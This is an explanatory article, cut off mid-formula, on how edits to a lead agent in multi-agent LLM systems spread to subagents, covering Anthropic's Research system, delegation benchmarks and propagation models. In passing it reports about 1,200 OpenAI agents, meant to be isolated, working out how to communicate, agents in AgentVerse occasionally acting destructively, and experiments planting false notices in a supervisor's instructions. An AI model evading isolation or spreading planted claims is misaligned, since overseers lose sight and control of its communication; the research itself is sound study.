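# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent LLM systems: how changes to a lead agent alter subagent behaviour

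## What lead agents and subagents are, and what "emergent" means here

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs), or several copies of one, work on the same task. In a common design, a model called the lead agent divides the task, writes instructions for other models called subagents, and combines their results. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can work this way, and so does the Research feature of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. People who build such systems report that a small edit to the lead agent can change what the subagents do, even when nobody has edited the subagents.

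A language model takes in text and produces more text. The text it takes in is its context, which has a maximum length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt is the part of the context that holds instructions. A model works only from its context and what it learned in training, so if a fact is in neither, the model has to look it up, guess it or do without.

A model on its own only writes text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query, and ordinary program code runs the search and puts the results into the context. A function the model can call this way is a tool. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as an LLM that uses tools in a loop. The LLM calls a tool, reads the result, chooses the next step and continues until it is done. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer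 and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an LLM plus a harness, which is the code that assembles prompts, runs tools and keeps track of the work. So "a change to the lead agent" can mean a different model, a different prompt or different code around them.

A brief is the set of instructions that a lead agent writes for a subagent. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal assistants, the whole interface between the two agents is essentially a prompt. The lead describes the task in ordinary language. The subagent interprets that description in light of its own instructions and returns only the result, without its reasoning. Other writers call the lead an orchestrator or main agent and the subagents workers.

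### One query through Anthropic's Research system

One test question for the Research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 shows how the system's parts work together. The task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

When the question arrives, the software creates a lead agent. The lead first thinks in writing about which tools fit, how hard the question is, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. It saves this plan to a memory outside its context so that the plan isn't lost when the software cuts the context off beyond 200,000 tokens. Then it writes the briefs and starts three to five subagents at once, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic*, a commentary by a software developer (Willison, 2025), quotes at length from the published prompt, which instructed the lead to typically start three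 subagents in parallel unless the query was straightforward.

Each subagent starts with its own context. It searches, evaluates the results, looks for gaps, rewrites its query and searches again. It may read many pages, but the lead receives only the condensed findings. In the 2025 version, the lead had to wait for the whole set of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another.

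The lead then combines the subagents' reports and decides whether more research is needed. If so, it can start more subagents or revise its strategy. Otherwise, the loop ends and the system passes the findings to a citation agent, which goes through the documents and the final report to find where each citation belongs. The user then gets the report with its sources.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. On the board-member question, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic published the relative gain without the underlying scores, and the two systems probably used different numbers of tokens. In the company's data, an agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a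 chat. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. It interpreted this to mean that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. The published figures don't show how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work between a lead and subagents and how much came from using more tokens.

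Anthropic's 2025 figure is also no guide to what delegation does for a current model. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 166 office-type tasks to eight 2026 models, each working once alone and once as a lead with subagents. Delegation raised the cost for nearly all of them, by between $0.10 and $4.20 a task. Most of the open-source models solved more tasks with subagents. For example, the share of tasks Qwen3.8-Max solved rose by 10.2 percentage points, for an extra dollar a task, and Kimi K3 gained as much while becoming cheaper. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved fewer tasks with subagents and took more steps. The *MS-Eval* and Anthropic findings can both be right, because the *MS-Eval* tasks differed from Anthropic's broad searches.

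In the same study, Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which the multi-agent set-up did better than the single agent. In 305 of them, the lead had started no subagents. Having the option to start them, along with the instructions that came with it, had changed how the lead worked.

### Why people build them

Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026) describes three situations in which several agents consistently did better than one. The most basic is when a model's context fills up with material irrelevant to the current step, which tends to make the model perform worse. Anthropic's example is a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history may exceed 2,000 tokens, but the diagnosis needs perhaps 50 to 100. A subagent can read the history and return a summary.

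Another reason to use subagents is parallel work, though it does not always save time. In 2025 Anthropic reported that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, compared with its own earlier, sequential version. By January 2026 it was telling developers that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation, and that the benefit to expect is thoroughness. The last reason is specialisation, since an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some jobs need conflicting instructions, such as being patient with customers and strict about code.

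The design works poorly for tasks in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other. According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work. The company had also seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked as well.

### What a lead agent controls

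The brief is the lead's most direct means of controlling a subagent, and it is often the subagent's only source of information about the user's purpose. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates physics into computer-checkable proofs. Its subagents cannot see the lead's conversation and work only with the instructions, notes, files and model that the lead assigns. The notes, which can matter as much as the task, may include a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, or an earlier subagent's memo on where to find useful lemmas. If the lead leaves out the memo, the next subagent has to search for the lemmas again.

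The lead also decides whether to delegate and to how many subagents. Whether it delegates varies widely with the model and the types of subagent available. Ding and colleagues labelled each task in advance as needing subagents or not. GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents in 93.5% of the tasks that did not need them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started none in 52.8% of the tasks that did need them when its menu offered general-purpose subagents, but in only 16.8% when the menu offered specialists such as a financial analyst. Switching to specialists also raised its rate of needless delegation from 9.0% to 57.1%.

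In some systems, the lead also assigns tools and models. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of how well models manage subagents, the lead sets each subagent's system prompt (its standing instructions), its model, its tools and the files it may open. A lead that can read only text must pass images to a subagent whose model can process them. If the lead picks the wrong model, the subagent fails however good the brief is.

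The 2025 Research system allowed no feedback while subagents were running. *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of how to apportion credit among agents, includes a centralised design in which the lead writes one subtask for each worker, reads the accumulated findings and sends short coordination messages before each worker's next turn. This lead has no tools for acting on the world. It plans, coordinates, decides after each round whether the evidence is sufficient, and writes the answer. Deciding when to stop is also a form of control, because stopping early leaves the subagents fewer rounds in which to find a mistake.

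Current products give the lead more of these powers than the 2025 system did. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation as of late November 2026, the lead can choose a subagent's model, send it corrections during a task, stop it and later resume it. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction.

People, rather than the lead, control some settings. In Claude Code the developer can restrict a subagent's tools, and by default at most 20 subagents run at once and they nest at most three layers deep. Subagents can also receive text other than the lead's brief. An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with a fresh context, which usually includes the project's instruction files as well as the brief. A "fork", a special kind of subagent, inherits the lead's entire conversation, so an experimenter who edits the lead's prompt and then looks only at the briefs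 would miss what a fork has read directly.

### The claim about small changes

In the June 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems have emergent behaviours, which arise without specific programming. It gave the example that "small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how subagents behave". No experiment accompanies this statement. It comes from engineers who had watched their own system closely, so it is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of how large or general the effect is. The statement has three parts: nobody specified the behaviour, the behaviour is sensitive to the lead agent, and the change is hard to predict. Any one of these can be true without the others.

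Emergent behaviour here means behaviour of the whole system that no single agent's prompt or code specifies. To show that a behaviour is unspecified, one compares the trace (the full record of a run) with the prompts and code and finds something that no instruction accounts for. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example from AgentVerse, a 2023 system in which every agent had an assigned role. Although nobody had designed them to, agents volunteered help to their peers, conformed when others criticised them, and occasionally did something destructive.

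This test is easy to pass, since hardly anything an LLM writes is specified word for word. It also leaves open where the behaviour came from. van Duijn and colleagues note that when simulated agents converge on a social norm, the norm may have arisen from their interaction, or each model may have retrieved it from its training data. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposed a stricter test based on information theory. Roughly, it measures how much the agents' present states reveal about their later ones, and how much of that information exists only in the combination of agents, not in any single agent. Riedl applied it to groups playing a guessing game without direct communication. With plain prompts, the groups showed strong patterns over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them,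 and Riedl concluded that prompt design can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective. These groups had no lead, so the study supports the idea that wording can change how agents coordinate, but does not show what an edit to a lead would do.

Testing whether subagents are sensitive to changes in the lead requires an intervention. The experimenter changes something in the lead, keeps the subagents' models, prompts and tools the same, and compares what the subagents do before and after. Each version needs more than one run. Anthropic noted that its agents behaved differently between runs even with identical prompts, and van Duijn and colleagues explain that this gets worse with several agents because a small variation in one agent's output cascades through everything that follows. The effect of the edit has to be distinguishable from this run-to-run variation. To claim that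 the lead is special, the experimenter should also test the effect of an equally small edit to a subagent.

Unpredictability is the hardest of the three to establish, and a large effect is not enough to establish it. If an engineer tells the lead to start six subagents instead of three, the amount of searching will probably rise a great deal, as anyone would expect. Better evidence would be a forecast that someone wrote down before the runs and that turned out wrong. It also matters how well the forecaster knows the system. In the same post, Anthropic advised developers to watch their agents work step by step, because an accurate mental model of an agent can make the most impactful changes obvious. If so, some of the unpredictability comes from people not yet knowing their system well. An effect can also be predictable on average but not in a single run. For example, an edit might reliably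 raise the share of duplicated searches over a hundred runs, though no one could say which runs will have them.

Anthropic's early agents consistently chose pages optimised for search engines over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. No prompt had asked for this, but anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted it the next time. The post doesn't link the behaviour to the lead agent.

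*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, uses emergence in a stronger sense, to mean capabilities or goals that a group has but its members lack. It calls discussion of these phenomena quite speculative because they are hard to identify in theory and in practice. The claim about lead agents is more modest, since it doesn't require the group to have capabilities or goals of its own. It is also much easier to test, by changing the lead and recording what the subagents do.

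### Agents without a lead

Much of the research on emergent behaviour in LLMs concerns agents that are peers. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a "shared state" design in which agents read from and write to a common store without a coordinator. The system's behaviour comes from the agents' interactions rather than from a plan set from above, which makes outcomes less predictable. For example, two agents can keep responding to each other's findings, using up tokens without making progress. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that in the summer of 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had worked out how to communicate. They had no appointed lead, although one of them later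 took on a coordinating role.

Findings about peer agents can't be assumed to hold for lead agents, because influence spreads differently in the two designs. Among peers, influence can start with any agent and eventually return to it. With a lead, most influence passes through one agent, which makes the lead an information bottleneck and a convenient place to intervene and measure. Some systems combine features of both designs. *Agents that Matter* includes a hybrid in which workers receive both the lead's messages and their peers' findings, and some Claude Code subagents can message other agents in the session. In such systems, a subagent may change its behaviour after an edit to the lead because of information from another subagent.

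## How a change in the lead agent spreads to every subagent

In the simplest design, the lead agent writes its briefs once and each subagent then works alone on its own brief. An edit to the lead can reach the subagents only through those briefs. A short formula describes this case:

P(y | lead) = Σ_b P(b | lead) × Π_i P(yᵢ | bᵢ)

Here "lead" means the lead agent as set up for a given task, and b is one complete set of briefs it could write, with b₁ for the first subagent, b₂ for the second and so on. P(b | lead) is the probability that this lead writes that set. Similarly, y is a complete set of outputs, and yᵢ is the output of subagent i. P(yᵢ | bᵢ) is the subagent's response rule, the probability that it produces yᵢ when it receives bᵢ. Π multiplies these probabilities across the subagents, which is valid because isolated subagents cannot influence one another once the briefs exist. Σ_b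 sums the results over every set of briefs the lead could write.

An edit to the lead's prompt changes only P(b | lead), the probability that the lead writes a given brief b. The subagents respond to any given brief as they did before, but they behave differently because they receive different briefs. Suppose the edit makes the lead more likely to tell a subagent to search only English-language pages. The subagent will then do so more often, though it would have followed the same instruction before the edit.

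The formula also implies that if an edit makes no group of possible briefs more than 5 percentage points likelier, it can't make any kind of subagent output more than 5 points likelier. A small edit can still have a large effect, because changing a few words in the lead's prompt may change the briefs a great deal, and changing one word in a brief may make a subagent behave completely differently.

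The assumption that the brief is the only channel often fails in real systems. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, so changing those rules affects them even if every brief stays the same. The formula can still hold if bᵢ stands for everything subagent i receives from the lead, including tools and permissions. But it fails when subagents edit the same files or message each other, because one subagent's output then depends on another's and the probabilities no longer multiply.

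### One plan behind all the briefs

Suppose a lead agent plans a literature search and sometimes wrongly restricts it, for example to sources from the past year. It copies the plan into the briefs of four subagents, and all four follow it. An edit to the lead's prompt then raises the chance of a wrong restriction from 0.2 to 0.4. Because the subagents share one plan, the chance that all four search too narrowly also rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the lead had instead made the mistake independently in each brief, with the same probabilities, the chance of all four having it would have risen from 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 to 0.4⁴ = 0.0256.

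The average number of subagents with the restriction rises from 0.8 to 1.6 whether the mistakes are independent or come from a shared plan, so an experimenter who recorded only the average would miss the difference. With independent mistakes, at least one subagent would still look at older sources in 97% of runs after the edit, and the lead could notice that the reports disagree. With the shared plan, all four reports miss the older sources in 40% of runs, and they agree with one another. The effect would be weaker if subagents sometimes ignored the restriction. If each one follows it with probability 0.9, the chance that all four search too narrowly rises only from 0.13 to 0.26.

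Studies that trace real failures to their source disagree about how many start with the lead. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined four kinds of system, including deep research and coding, and attributed 32.4% of failures to individual subagents and most of the rest to the lead. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures, attributed 18–29% to lead and planner agents. It also found that failures clustered in the early steps of two hand-built systems, SWE-Agent and Magentic-One (in which a lead directs agents for web browsing, coding and other jobs), and linked them to the lead's planning and routing. Early failures were also the hardest to trace in Magentic-One, where automatic attribution found the right step for 8% of them and 52% of late ones. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from tracing errors.

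A hierarchy also offers few ways around a bad message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a 29,000-run experiment in which the experimenters introduced faults into messages between agents. Flat systems still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could travel by another path, while hierarchical and sequential systems completed about 3%. These were outright faults, so the results don't show what a mild change of wording would do.

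### Thresholds

Some of a lead agent's decisions are choices between discrete options. Anthropic reports that the prompt for its 2025 Research system included rules for using one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for direct comparisons and more than ten for complex research. Early versions, it says, had started 50 subagents for simple queries. Under such rules, an edit that makes the lead slightly more likely to classify a question as complex leaves most runs unchanged but multiplies the number of subagents in the others.

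Suppose a lead uses one agent for a simple question and ten for a complex one. If an edit raises the probability that the lead judges a particular question complex from 0.1 to 0.3, the average number of agents rises from 1.9 to 3.7, though every run still uses either one or ten. The same edit may have no effect on a question that is clearly simple or clearly complex, so a handful of test questions can easily give the wrong impression of what the edit does.

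Something similar can happen on a much smaller scale when a model picks a token. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest score. If the top two scores nearly tie, a slight change in the model's internal state can swap them, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in a committee of five agents discussing health financing. They altered the model's internal state at one token and checked whether the text changed within the next ten. It changed in 11.8% of 5,120 trials at near-ties and in none of 2,560 trials where one token scored clearly higher than the rest. Many of the changes came from very large alterations, and without the two largest sizes, the rate at near-ties was 3.7%.

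Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then followed 15 of the altered texts to the end of the discussion, and three led to a different final decision. They had picked these 15 because the text had already changed, so three in 15 is not a general rate. They also altered the model's internals directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often a prompt edit would change the outcome of a near-tie.

### Random sampling

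Most systems pick tokens partly at random, so an unchanged lead writes different plans on different runs. Developers often set a parameter called temperature to 0 to remove this randomness, but in practice some remains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of an agent typically diverged within the first tokens after the prompt, and that temperature 0 only delayed the divergence. On one programming task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens, then produced different solutions.

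Agents that use tools also diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared six models and found that 60% of first differences between runs fell within the first two steps. Agents were less consistent on vague tasks than on structured ones (0.52 against 0.72 on one of the study's scores), and the type of task affected consistency more than the choice of model. Neither finding comes from a lead with subagents, but a lead's first steps usually include writing the plan and the briefs, so an early divergence would give every subagent in the run a different starting point.

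Adding subagents doesn't average this variation away. Suppose each subagent's result receives a score, the shared plan determines the expected score m, and each subagent varies independently around m with variance σ². With n subagents, the variance of their average score is

Var(m) + σ²/n

More subagents shrink σ²/n, but Var(m), which comes from the lead, stays the same. Only repeated runs average it out.

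### Feedback over rounds

When the lead reads the subagents' reports and writes new briefs, those briefs depend on both the lead and all the earlier reports. A change to the lead therefore affects every round, and its early effects return to the lead in the reports, where they look like new evidence.

The best measurements of how small differences grow over rounds come from committees of peers, so they apply only loosely to lead agents. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran committees of five Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents for 20 rounds on 12 policy questions. They removed all randomness, so repeated runs were identical, and then gave the committees 20 versions of each question that differed only in phrasing or formatting. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds for nearly every question, and the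 final recommendation often changed. The versions tended to disagree less when the agents answered once without discussion, so discussion usually enlarged the differences that the wording had started.

In further experiments with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, Shimao and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same question. In one health scenario, the distance between runs grew at a rate that would multiply it by about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20 when the agents had no roles, and by about 2.5 when they did. The chair, whose role was to synthesise the discussion, is the member most like a lead agent. Removing that role reduced the growth more than removing any other. It slowed the divergence in all five scenarios tested, but the evidence was strong in only two. Letting agents see three earlier arguments instead of 15 also slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested, so a lead that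 rereads less of its own history might be more stable but forget useful findings.

### A plan that acts at every stage

Several research groups have turned these ideas into equations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, borrowed theirs from manufacturing, where a deviation at one station affects the later ones. They divide a run into stages. In a system with a lead, a stage is usually one instruction from the lead and the subagent's reply. Their model for such systems is

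xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ + G x₀ + H zₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

Each small letter is a list of numbers. At stage k, xₖ is the hidden state of the run, yₖ is what an observer can measure, such as a numerical encoding of the subagent's reply, and uₖ is the lead's instruction. The lead's initial plan is x₀, which for Magentic-One comes from counts of the plan's verified facts, its open or guessed items and its intended actions. The term zₖ is an abnormal disturbance, such as a wrong search result, while wₖ and vₖ are random noise. The capital letters are matrices that set how strongly each quantity affects the next.

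The term G x₀ appears at every stage, so a change in the plan keeps affecting the state throughout the run. A subagent's mistake enters once and lasts only as long as F carries it forward. For example, suppose each quantity is a single number, with invented values F = 0.5 and G = H = 1. A mistake of size 1 at the first stage shifts the state by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. A change of size 1 in the plan shifts it by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually by almost 2.

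Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to recorded runs and used it to find the step at which a failed run had gone wrong. On Magentic-One, it identified the exact step in 39.3% of cases, compared with 31.5% for the best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for guessing. When they set F to zero, which removes the carry-over between stages, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.6% on a simple chain of tool calls. On Magentic-One it fell only from 39.3% to 35.9%, a drop about as large as the variation between repeats of the analysis, and it barely changed on a third dataset, with agents connected in a graph. With a second version of the method, trained on labelled faults, accuracy fell more on Magentic-One (from 36.3% to 25.2%) than on the chain (from 36.9% to 35.1%). Carry-over between stages therefore helps to locate faults in both kinds of system, though how much it helps depends on the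 version of the method. Setting F to zero does not test G, the term that matters most for an edit to the lead.

The model assumes that effects are linear, so that doubling a change doubles its consequences, and that the noise follows a bell curve. It would fail at a threshold, where a slight change in the plan adds nine subagents. An edit to the lead may also change the model's matrices, and a model fitted to runs of the old version would then give wrong predictions for the new one.

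### A false claim that spreads like an infection

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim from agent to agent. They write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t, and update it as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. β is the probability that reading a message passes the claim on, and δ is the probability that an agent later drops it. The square bracket is the probability that agent i picks up the claim from at least one of the agents it reads.

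While few agents hold the claim, it becomes more common if βρ(A) > δ. A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back. For a lead that exchanges messages with four subagents, ρ(A) is √4 = 2, so the claim becomes more common at first if 2β > δ.

To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and counted how many repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. For a group with a central agent, the best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0, and the codeword reached everyone. The curves match the data closely, but this is weak evidence because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four data points. Repeating a codeword is also easier than coming to rely on a false claim.

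Their more informative experiment for lead agents added a plausible but outdated notice about a data source to one agent's standing instructions and varied which agent received it. In a LangGraph system, where a supervisor directs workers, 100% of agents adopted the notice when the supervisor received it and 9.7% when a worker did. In CrewAI, which has a manager, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The notice therefore spread six to ten times as far from the lead as from a subagent given the same edit.

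The growth condition is useful only where messages circulate, so it is a poor guide to the simplest lead-and-subagent design. If the lead briefs its subagents and nobody reports back, there are no loops, ρ(A) is 0 and the condition predicts no growth. Yet a claim in the lead's plan can reach every subagent in one pass. The one-way chain in the codeword test also has ρ(A) = 0, and the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. Another weakness is that the update rule gives every agent the same β, as though a subagent were as likely to believe another subagent as its lead. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

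### A measure of how far agents bend

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measure gradual shifts in the values that agents express, such as how strongly an answer favours tradition or national security. An LLM judge scores the answers from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues show an agent five answers from other agents, vary how far those answers lean towards a value, and fit a straight line:

y = β x̄ + c + ε

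Here x̄ is the average score of the answers the agent reads, y is the score of its own answer, c is a constant, ε is the error and β is now a slope, called susceptibility. With a slope of 0.4, a one-point shift in the average score of what the agent reads moves its own score by 0.4 points. Averaged over 56 values, the slope was 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, all older models. A straight line fitted most values reasonably well but a few hardly at all. Across ten values, the agent's score moved over a range of about 6 points when the other agents argued for or against the value, and about 2 points when they only took a confident tone.

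A companion measure, system susceptibility, covers the whole system:

SS = (1/|O|) × Σ_v |y_v(changed) − y_v(base)| / Δ

O is the set of agents whose outputs count as final, Δ is the size of the shift the experimenter tries to cause in one agent, and the sum runs over the agents v in O. SS is the average movement in the final outputs per point of intended shift. SS was larger when the disturbed agent was central or had many agents downstream, which fits what Xie and colleagues found for supervisors.

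Liu and colleagues also ran a test much closer to an edit of a lead agent. Three Qwen3-8B agents wrote opinion pieces together. A planner made an outline, a drafter wrote the text and a reviser polished it. In half of the 36 runs, the planner's prompt included an instruction to hold a certain value strongly, while the other two prompts stayed the same. GPT-5-mini scored each stage's text for that value from 1 to 7. The drafter and reviser passed on almost all of the planner's emphasis. For the value of detachment from worldly concerns, final pieces scored 3.00 without the instruction and 6.89 with it. For national security, they scored 4.00 and 7.00.

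The result for national security is stronger than the slope predicts. Qwen3-8B's slope for that value was 0.81, so about two-thirds of the planner's three-point shift should have remained after two hand-offs, giving a final score near 6. A drafter probably treats an outline as instructions to carry out, whereas an agent in the slope experiment reads its peers' answers as opinions to weigh. A slope measured among peers may therefore understate how far subagents follow a lead. The planner's outlines already scored 7.00, the top of the scale, so the judge could not have recorded it if the drafter or the reviser had strengthened the value further.

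## What happens when the lead agent's prompt is edited

Very few researchers have edited only the lead agent's prompt and recorded what the other agents did. Two experiments described above come close. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice into a supervisor's instructions, and Liu and colleagues told a planner to hold a certain value strongly. Both edits added content that the other agents could repeat, so they reveal little about the effect of rewording a prompt. Two more studies from 2026 changed what the lead knew about its subagents or how it had to plan, but mainly recorded whether it delegated and to whom. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of Anthropic's claim, which would be to reword a lead's prompt slightly, run both versions many times and compare the subagents' traces.

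One reason for the shortage is that it is hard to change one behaviour at a time by editing a prompt. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), a study of leaders in teams of LLM agents, points out that deleting a passage does not simply remove one behaviour, because the effect of the text depends on how the model interprets it. The leaders in that study choose from a small set of explicit actions, which an experimenter can switch off one at a time. Other experiments vary something other than a lead's prompt, such as a manager's power to reject work in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), or the prompts of a whole group without a lead, as Riedl did.

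### Edits to the lead alone

The cleanest comparison, in *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of describing the available models in the lead's system prompt. Eleven models available in late April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each took a turn as the lead. The lead could do a task itself or pass parts of it to other models, up to ten times per task. A subagent saw only its own system prompt and the text the lead wrote for it. In both versions of the experiment, the lead had a tool for looking up a profile of each model, with its past success rates on seven skills. The only difference was that in one version, the lead's system prompt also contained about 30 lines describing the models.

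| Test | Delegations per task, without → with descriptions | Average score, without → with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need research and tools) | 0.19 → 0.31 | 0.408 → 0.403 |
| BFCL (function calls over several turns) | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.539 → 0.533 |
| τ-bench (customer service under company rules) | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.694 → 0.672 |

The leads delegated about 1.6 times as often on GAIA and twice as often on BFCL when the prompt included the descriptions. But leads that had neither the descriptions nor the look-up tool delegated most, 0.41 times per task on GAIA, so more information did not consistently lead to more delegation.

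The descriptions may also have made the leads choose worse. Gao and colleagues found that leads picked the model with the best record on the skill they needed in 20.8% of 250 delegations with the descriptions in the prompt and in 29.5% of 122 without them. This 9-point gap could be chance, since its standard error would be about 5 percentage points even if the delegations were independent. Gao and colleagues suggest that a list in the prompt encourages the lead to match on model names instead of reading the profiles. That is plausible, but a lead that delegates less may also delegate only when the right choice is obvious.

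Scores fell by about one point overall, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The change in delegation would not have been visible from the scores alone. The leads delegated so rarely that even a much better choice of subagent could hardly have moved the average. Scores for individual models varied more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.1% on GAIA without the descriptions and 50.4% with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about two points. Gao and colleagues ran each combination of model, test and version once, so it is unclear how much of these differences would recur in a second run. They also did not compare what the subagents wrote when the lead called on them.

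Ding and colleagues' *MS-Eval* includes a similar comparison, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the lead and the same general-purpose subagents in each version. As described earlier, the lead delegated too little when it was free to decide. Ding and colleagues found that it delegated too much when it had to call a planning agent before doing anything else. This requirement also put the planning agent's advice into the lead's context, so the versions differed in more than the prompt's wording.

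Neither study made an equally large edit to a subagent, so neither shows that the lead is a special place to intervene. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-MAP*, developed a method that could test this. They rewrote one agent's prompt at a time, in up to ten ways, and kept its role, its output format and everything else in the system the same. For each rewrite they computed

yᵢₘ = (Lᵢₘ − L₀) / dᵢₘ

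L₀ is the system's average loss (1 minus its score) with the original prompts, and Lᵢₘ is the loss with rewrite m of agent i's prompt. dᵢₘ is the distance between the original prompt and the rewrite in an embedding, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. So yᵢₘ is the change in loss per unit of this distance. Mao and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts yᵢₘ from the direction in which the prompt's meaning changed, and used the model's steepness to measure the agent's sensitivity.

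Mao and colleagues applied the method to six workflows for coding, question answering and mathematics, all running on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. Improving the prompt of the most sensitive agent raised scores by an average of 3.81 percentage points, compared with 1.85 for an agent picked at random. The effect of an edit depends on which agent's prompt it changes. These workflows have a fixed structure and no lead that divides up the task, and they measured only the final result. But the same procedure would work with a lead and its subagents if the experimenter replaced the loss with, for example, the number of searches the subagents run.

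### Small rewordings and large corruptions

A lead agent also reads a prompt, so single-agent experiments can show whether a small rewording changes what it does, and sometimes it does. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that work in simulated public services without a set task. In a pilot of 80 runs, two models received either the original prompts or rewordings with the same meaning. In an education scenario, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all with the other. Each figure comes from ten runs, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference between none and all. The pilot shows that such large changes can happen, but it covered too few models to show how common they are.

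Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, asked which kinds of rewording matter most. They edited the question that a single agent received, in five ways. Two of these, paraphrases and synonyms, reworded the content. The other three changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. None of the edits was supposed to change the correct answer. Zhang and Guo counted how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question, and calculated

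Δ = (average rate after rewording) − (average rate after changes of presentation)

The researchers matched the two groups by edit size, so that a long paraphrase was not compared with a single line break. Across 68 combinations of model, test and prompting method, Δ averaged 19.69 percentage points. The ten models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

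There are good reasons to doubt the size of this gap. On Qwen2.5-14B, an eleventh model that Zhang and Guo had held back, Δ was only about 1 point in the four combinations where they had predicted a clear effect. When a second LLM judge re-marked a sample of the answers, Δ was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, little better than chance. In their breakdown of 28 combinations from the original set, Δ is positive in only 14, which is hard to reconcile with their overall count of 64 out of 68. A model with three billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the question even though another model checked them, whereas simple code made the changes of presentation and could preserve every number exactly.

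In the eleventh model's traces, the agent's first action stayed much the same after a paraphrase, but its written reasoning diverged from the original starting at the second step. If lead agents behave like this too, a developer who checks only the lead's first action after an edit could miss a change in the briefs that follow.

The next question is whether a changed prompt alters the choice of subagent. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, studied this with a router, a small trained network that picks which of ten language models to use and in what order. To measure the shift in its choices they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

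D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

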